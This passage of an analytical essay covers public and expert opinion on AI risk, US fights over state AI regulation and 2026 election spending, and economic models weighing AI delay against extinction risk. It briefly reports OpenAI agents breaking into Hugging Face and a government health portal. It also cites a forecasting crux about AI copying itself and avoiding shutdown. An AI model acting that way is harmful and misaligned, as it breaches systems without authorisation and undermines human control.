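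Moral objections had a narrower effect. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions, a view close to Leo XIV's, were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but this belief had little to do with their opinion of other military uses. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. A treaty limited to such weapons would therefore face much less public resistance than a general ban on military AI.

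Most surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. One possible reason is that if AI is dangerous, a country without it may be vulnerable to one that has it. Another is that people who think AI is very powerful may expect both great risks and great military advantages. Either way, convincing people that AI is dangerous will not necessarily make them want less of it, and may persuade a nationalist that his own country should have it first.

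### Experts who saw the same evidence

The public may disagree about AI because most people know little about it. If that were the main reason, experts should move closer to agreement after debating for long enough. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom had worked in technology. The students supported using AI far more than the public did, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, but were equally supportive of government regulation. They also differed from the public in age, income and all four values, so technical knowledge may not explain their greater support for using AI.

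The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of discussion more directly in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people worried about AI, all specialists in AI or related risks, and 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Over eight weeks in 2023, they read the same material, questioned one another and revised their forecasts.

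At the start, the median member of the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and ignorance of the other side's arguments could no longer explain much of the difference.

The institute also looked for cruxes, beliefs that, if changed, would also change a person's position. It focused on questions that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point. To take an invented example, if no such evidence appeared and a worried forecaster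 lowered her estimate from 20% to 17%, she would still be almost 17 points above a sceptic who had stayed near zero.

The two groups expected fairly similar events before 2030 and disagreed mostly about what would follow. Their forecasts were also much closer for a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave such an outcome a 30% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore thought that AI could eventually go badly wrong, but that it would take much longer, leaving people time to respond.

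The participants' forecasts rested on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be gradual and thought that a prediction as unusual as human extinction needed very strong evidence. The worried participants thought that building something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. Supporters of permissionless innovation and of precaution disagree about the burden of proof in much the same way. But the participants were arguing about what would happen, not what governments should do, and a sceptic could still support an audit because it would cost little and guard against a risk they thought unlikely.

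The institute chose participants for their opposing forecasts, not their politics, and 22 people are too few to represent experts in general. The two groups also had different backgrounds, since most of the sceptics were general forecasters, while the worried participants had chosen to work on AI or related risks, perhaps because they were already worried. Participants' predictions about how they would react to new evidence may also be wrong. They made these predictions three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a real incident may change people's minds more or less than they expected.

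## How lawmakers, companies and donors have acted

Votes, lawsuits and donations test people's commitments more severely than polls do, because answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent. A senator who votes on an AI bill may lose donors or voters over it, and a company that supports a rule will have to obey it. But these actions are harder to interpret than poll answers, because a belief, a campaign gift and a coming election can all lead to the same vote.

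### The vote on the ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. They put it into Donald Trump's tax and budget bill, which the House passed. A state that enforced AI laws would have risked losing federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies.

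Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the leading Republican opponent, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That result is a poor guide to individual senators' commitments. Several senators had supported the moratorium, but at most one of them voted to keep it once it was certain to lose. Blackburn herself had been willing to accept a five-year moratorium only days earlier.

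The vote left states free to pass laws against catastrophic risks, but the reasons senators gave had little to do with those risks. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, spoke about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup (2025) reported that the dissenting Republicans worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments.

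A believer in states' rights would have opposed the moratorium, as the 17 governors did. But governors and attorneys general of either party also stood to lose some of their own power.

### Later attempts at preemption

By March 2026, Republicans had twice tried and failed to pass preemption by attaching it to unrelated bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. The table lists the other main attempts, most of them described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

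| Date | Measure | Main effect | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump's Executive Order 14365 | The Justice Department challenges state AI laws, and states with "onerous" ones lose some broadband money | No court ruling on preemption |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Congress would bar states from regulating AI development | No statute |
| June 2026 | Draft bill by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | States could not regulate how companies build AI for three years | The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
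| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | State laws would give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | States could not add duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Trahan wants stricter state laws to survive |

The White House proposed an AI framework that would leave states in charge of fraud, child protection and the location of data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). House Republican leaders endorsed it at once. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained that it lacked strong accountability for AI companies, and Blackburn called it a roadmap, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

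Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have required tougher audits than the law Illinois adopted a month later. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months instead of once a year, and a breach could have cost $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft also used California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Obernolte chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, so at least one senior Republican objected mainly to the states' authority and was willing to accept strict rules if the federal government made them.

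The bargain changed after the 3 November elections, which gave Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could go further. The election had changed which party needed the other's votes, so neither sponsor had to change their mind about AI for this to happen.

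### Action in the states

State legislatures kept passing AI laws despite opposition from the Trump administration and technology lobbyists. The main examples are the Illinois audit law and New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Democratic governors responded differently to pressure. Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade association had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices before any court had ruled. The Connecticut and Colorado laws deal mostly with employment and consumer protection, so they are weak evidence of attitudes to catastrophic risk.

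### The Republican split

The Republicans who work most closely with the technology industry, including Cruz, the House leaders and Sacks, want one light set of national rules. Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and many state politicians are more willing to regulate the companies or to let the states do it. Some of Trump's most loyal supporters opposed his executive order, and the Republican-controlled Texas legislature passed its own AI law with votes from both parties.

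Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Many market liberals would divide responsibility in much the same way, but unlike them, Fiefia wants new duties for developers. He also thinks even a three-year freeze on state laws is far too long for AI.

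Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Bannon, a nationalist, both want the federal government to restrain AI companies, which a left-right scale would not predict. They could support the same inspection bill, since Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have already written one together. Despite their shared hostility to the companies, they disagree about stopping development. Sanders called for a pause after the incidents of July 2026, while Bannon wants a regulator but no halt, because he also wants to keep China behind.

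### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, fought over AI rules. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that a related group, Public First Action, had raised, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections.

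The two networks' positions are closer than their donors' reputations suggest. Both support some safeguards, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website. Leading the Future (2025) promised to back candidates who want a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", a much milder position than the one in Andreessen's manifesto. Either its donors accept some rules in practice, or they know that few voters would support a candidate who wanted none.

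NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Some of the candidates had a clear record on AI.

| Race | Spending | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary in June | Leading the Future, $8 million against; Public First, $15 million for | Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act | Lost |
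| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for | Darline Graham, a Republican whom opponents tied to data centres | Lost |
| California, House | Public First, for | Scott Wiener, author of the state's frontier AI law | Won |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, for | Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI Act | Won |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future, over $2 million for | Byron Donalds, a Republican who later supported state AI rules | Won |

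Bores, an author of frontier AI rules, lost even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. The Leading the Future network helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, might be worse for the industry. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network might have done better to support Bores, according to a news report reproduced by Encode.

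On 3 November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and eight candidates with even chances would expect 44 wins out of 48 even if it changed no votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found this pattern in the crypto industry's main super PAC, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

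Public First's victories also do not prove that voters wanted rules for frontier AI. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI dispute paid for the advertisements. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Some advertisements barely mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one funded by Leading the Future's Republican arm that presented a candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China.

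Opposition to data centres was much easier to see. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and several Democrats won after campaigning against them. But voters worried about electricity bills can oppose a data centre without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. The appeal to nationalism may also have failed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, as saying that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

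### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed minds

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If evidence changes people's commitments, those who had opposed restraint should have become more willing to accept it. The table compares positions before and after the Hugging Face attack.

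| Person or company | Before | By the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Supported regulation | Called for a slowdown |
| OpenAI | Supported some state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews | Called for mandatory national rules |
| David Sacks | Opposed state AI laws | Accepted that companies with truly dangerous models should slow themselves |
| Mark Zuckerberg | His company lobbied against state AI rules | Saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown |
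| Donald Trump | Wanted American dominance and few rules | Opposed a slowdown but signed a voluntary accord |

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to match that step, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The "Pacing the Frontier" letter made a similar appeal. Signing such a letter is evidence of a change of mind only if the signer had previously opposed restraint, and Amodei had not opposed it.

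OpenAI made its call for mandatory rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). But the report that Encode reproduced, written just after the New York primary in June, already described the company as supporting mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. The July attack cannot have caused that earlier change. It may have made OpenAI more insistent, or the company may have continued in a direction it had already chosen.

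Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Someone who had always trusted companies to correct their mistakes could see the summer's events as confirmation, since the companies found the problems and responded. Keeping the same position therefore doesn't prove that someone ignored the evidence.

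Market position could explain the same pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models than Meta in September, so a slower industry would have protected their lead. The leaders also knew more about how their own systems had behaved. Someone who gave up money or an advantage by changing position would be better evidence. Sacks comes closest, because he accepted restraint that his allies in the industry had resisted.

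Trump's words changed less than his administration's conduct. In May, after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, officials considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Market liberals object to approval before release more than to any other measure. A specific security threat seems to have moved officials further than general warnings about AI had, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

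### The accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

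Illinois also requires an external auditor. The Trump administration accepted the audit itself but opposed state laws like the one in Illinois, so it must have objected to compulsion or to the states' role. The accord is less useful for comparing the companies. Anthropic wanted a slowdown and Meta did not, yet both signed, perhaps because nobody can enforce the promise.

Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House refers to "super intelligence" and Beijing to AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun and said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China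 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The agreement fits Trump's nationalism better than it might seem to, because a warning about a runaway system does not affect which country is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than such limited results.

Making the channel work may require more of Trump than signing the agreement did. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. California already requires such reports, but they go to the state. Trump, who opposes burdensome rules, would need at least one federal reporting rule or would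 have to rely on companies to report voluntarily.

### Belief, money and votes

Ideological commitments predicted some of this behaviour well. Andreessen has spent heavily on candidates who favour light regulation, which is consistent with his manifesto. But he also invests in AI companies, so he has both ideological and financial reasons to support these candidates, and it is impossible to tell from his donations which matter more.

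Financial interest alone does not explain the behaviour of Brockman and Anthropic. Anthropic and Brockman's company, OpenAI, both sell frontier models and would have to obey many of the same rules, yet Brockman and Anthropic funded opposing networks. Their interests may still differ in detail. Brockman also withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. He may have changed his mind about the campaign or wanted to keep his staff.

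Donors could not rely on the politicians they helped. Donalds came to support state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Both positions were popular with voters. They may also have been sincere, but the only way to tell is to see what each man does when voters want the opposite.

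Lobbyists have an easier task than donors, because blocking a law takes less support than passing one. A bill must pass both houses of Congress, then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republicans. A network could lose most of its close races and still block a bill if a few friendly senators refuse to support it.

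Its money may also discourage politicians from supporting regulation at all. Molly White told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to introduce an audit bill. Because she would cast no vote and receive no donation, someone studying the record could not tell her from a colleague who had never wanted audits.

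## Does delay cost more than it saves?

The political record cannot show whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Accelerationists argue that people will die during a delay who would have been saved by faster progress, while supporters of restraint argue that moving too fast could kill everyone. Both may be right, so the answer depends on which loss is larger.

### People now alive

About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8.2 billion. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by

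60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points

This threshold applies to the absolute reduction in risk, so the share of the risk that a delay must remove depends on how large the risk was to begin with. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried forecasters ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If they meant extinction, they should accept a year's delay that removed about 4% of that risk. The sceptics ended with a median of 0.12%, and on that estimate even a year's delay that removed all of the risk would cause about six times as many deaths as it prevented.

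The threshold also moves a long way with the assumptions. Except in the second row, AI prevents all deaths.

| Assumption | Break-even reduction in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only lives now in being count | 0.73 |
| The same, but AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.073 |
| Life-years count, and people live normal lifespans | 0.37 |
| Life-years count, and AI ends ageing | 0.73 |
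| 60 billion future people also count | 0.09 |
| 10¹⁶ future people also count | 0.0000006 |

Counting life-years lowers the threshold because the people who die each year are mostly old. Suppose each of them would otherwise have lived another 20 years, while the average person alive has 40 years left. A year's delay would then mean losing 1.2 billion life-years, and extinction would mean losing 328 billion. But if AI also ended ageing, an 80-year-old it saved would have as long to live as anyone else, and the threshold would return to 0.73.

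### Future people

Counting future people adds far more to the harm of extinction than to the harm of a year's delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that standard utilitarians should put safety before speed, because what matters most is whether humanity ever develops the technology to support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. He argued this even though every year of delay loses a great many lives that people could have lived. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a civilisation with this technology would last a billion years. A year's delay would lose about a billionth of its value, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years.

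That calculation leaves out other threats to humanity's survival during the delay. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safe AI would remove it, then each year of delay exposes the whole future to that risk and is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. This is much closer to the threshold for people now alive than to one in a billion, so a longtermist may have less reason to wait than the number of future lives suggests. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the two risks and concludes that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be rational for humanity, though any such estimate is very speculative.

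### When to launch superintelligence

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) considered the interests of people now alive in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

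Neither limit is much use to someone who could wait a year and launch more safely. Bostrom therefore adds safety work that removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. The best delay in years is then

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk at the start, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *s* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If the work removes 10% of the risk each year, *s* is about 0.105. A result of zero or less means launching at once. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

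| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

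Very fast safety work shortens the wait because it soon finishes the job, and very slow work often makes waiting pointless.

The results depend on assumptions that reasonable people disagree about. With a 50% risk at the start and safety work that removes 1% of it a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately.

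Bostrom's assumed death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He sets it at 1 in 40 a year so that people have 40 years left on average, but at that rate about 200 million people alive today would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. With a 20% risk and safety work that removes 10% of the risk a year, his formula gives a wait of 8 months at his death rate and more than 11 years at a rate of 0.73%. The second figure is somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the right answer under his other assumptions is probably years rather than months.

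Bostrom also finds that the best pause often comes soon after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, and lasts from a few months to a few years. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety work to go fastest in this period, when developers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the work then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve.

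Accelerationists could quote the first half of that advice, and supporters of restraint the second half. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the question of future people to later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong predicted that people would use the calculation as vague support for speed, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for people now alive could still be one part of a fuller moral view. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it gives no reason to act on that concern alone.

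### Growth against extinction

AI might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. He imagined an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, and he stressed that the risk figure was made up. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones describes this with the utility function

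*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

or *ū* + ln *c* when γ = 1. Here *c* is consumption per person, with the American average today set to 1, and *ū* makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. The larger γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility has no upper limit. With γ above 1, utility can never exceed *ū*, even if consumption becomes infinite.

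Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

where δ is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less to gain. With a growth rate of 10% and a risk of 1%, they should stop when *v* reaches 10.

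With logarithmic utility, *v* is 6 + ln *c*, so it reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4 and people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when the cumulative risk is 4%. With γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when it is 2%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the first year's risk would be equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while growth would add only 10%, so an average American should never start under any of these values of γ.

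Poorer people may have good reason to disagree. Someone with γ = 2 who lives on half the American average has a *v* of only 2.5. For that person, a 2% risk in the first year of AI is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, but the year still brings a gain of 10%.

Jones then worked out the largest one-off risk worth accepting in return for permanent benefits. The normal growth rate is 2%, and "longer lives" means the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

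| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because extra money soon adds little to people's well-being. Longer lives can justify more risk because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. Andreessen's case for speed is therefore much stronger when it rests on preventing deaths than when it rests on abundance. Jones finds the very high limits on acceptable risk near γ = 1 unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

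When he discounted the far future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, as a longtermist would expect. His most surprising result is that it rose to 91% when he also added longer lives. If the birth rate stays the same and people live longer, the population becomes larger in every later generation, and a utilitarian who counts all those people will accept a large risk for their sake.

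Jones's result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because he compares using AI now with never using it. If people could wait for a safer version, they could have the longer lives later without accepting a 91% risk. Jones says he leaves out safety research and that waiting may be best until the risk can't be lowered further. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse.

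Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to Jones's model. A coding error made the program return decisions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected code, announced in August 2025, showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

### When faster growth is safer

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner question whether slower progress is safer at all. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they begin with dangers that continue for as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology, such as the danger of nuclear war. They call this state risk. The chance of surviving it indefinitely is

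*S* = *e*^(−*X*)

where *X* is the yearly risk added up over all future years.

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk of extinction before it becomes safe. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of survival is 61%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the chance of survival would be 78%. If progress stopped during the stage, the 1% risk would continue every year and extinction would eventually be certain.

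This argument for speed needs a safe period at the end, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect one. In their model, a society can consume up to *A*, its level of technology, but it may keep only a share *x* and give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β

where β is greater than 1 and greater than α, which is positive. If α = 1 and β = 2, a society that doubles its technology and gives up half of what it could then consume is as rich as before and faces half the yearly risk.

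Richer people are more willing to make this sacrifice, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, a path that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth makes the risk fall sooner, and people who expect faster growth also have more reason to protect the future now. This happens only if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough as people get richer. A high γ, which makes people cautious in Jones's model, therefore helps to make growth safe in this one.

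Several changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

*The danger comes from each step.* Transition risk is the risk that comes from developing a technology, as when a laboratory makes a dangerous virus or a company switches on an AI whose effects it cannot predict. Taking the steps faster does not directly change the total risk if each step carries a fixed risk, but it can raise the total if hurried steps are more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so the total risk doubles. More spending on safety could offset this increase.

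*Safety measures improve with time.* Treaties, laws and public understanding may improve over the years, however fast technology advances. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety improves on a fixed schedule while technology makes the world more dangerous. Humanity has some chance of surviving for ever if technology advances slowly enough, but none if it advances faster.

*Only some technologies speed up.* The result for state risk without a policy response applies only when everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Speeding up AI while vaccines and cyber defence stay at their present pace does not meet that condition. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article subtitled "the solution to AI risk", uses the model to suggest that faster may be safer, but a faster race in AI is not a general speed-up of technology. Buterin's d/acc fits the result better because he wants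 defensive technologies to advance first.

A richer society can afford more safety, but it may not choose policies that provide it. A comment reproduced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of rivals can make a society spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich it becomes. An earlier draft by Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

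Trammell and Aschenbrenner state their conclusion more cautiously in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They say that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Growth faster than that would increase total risk, so an accelerationist still has to show that the world is growing more slowly than the risk-minimizing rate.

AI creates both ongoing and one-time risks. A widely available model that helps people design pathogens is a danger every year until defences improve, which is a reason to improve them faster. Switching on a system that might escape control is a one-time risk, and delaying it helps only if it becomes safer in the meantime.

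### What people would need to measure

| Quantity | How well people know it |
|---|---|
| Deaths each year | Well: about 60 million |
| Share of deaths that AI would prevent, and how soon | Poorly, since new treatments still need trials and distribution |
| Extinction risk from AI | Poorly: informed estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 |
| Share of that risk that a year's delay would remove | Hardly at all: Bostrom tries values from 0% to 99% |
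| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Fairly well for natural causes (below 1 in 870,000), poorly for human ones |
| How fast extra consumption loses its value (γ) | Roughly: economists usually assume more than 1 |
| Whether hurried steps are more dangerous (ζ) | Poorly |

The share of the risk that a year's delay would remove may be the easiest of the unknowns to influence, because it depends on what people do with the time. Suppose the risk is 10%. If safety researchers remove a tenth of it during a year's pause, the risk falls by one percentage point, which is more than the 0.73 points needed to offset the delay when AI would prevent all deaths. If the pause cuts them off from the newest models and they remove only a twentieth, the risk falls by half a point and the delay loses more lives than it saves.

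Some pauses would achieve even less. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances more suddenly and dangerously once development resumes. A pause that comes too early may also seem pointless and make people unwilling to support a later one. But developers can do more safety work without pausing. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests raising the share of resources spent on safety while keeping growth constant. If that worked as well as a pause, it would save the patients who would have died during the delay.

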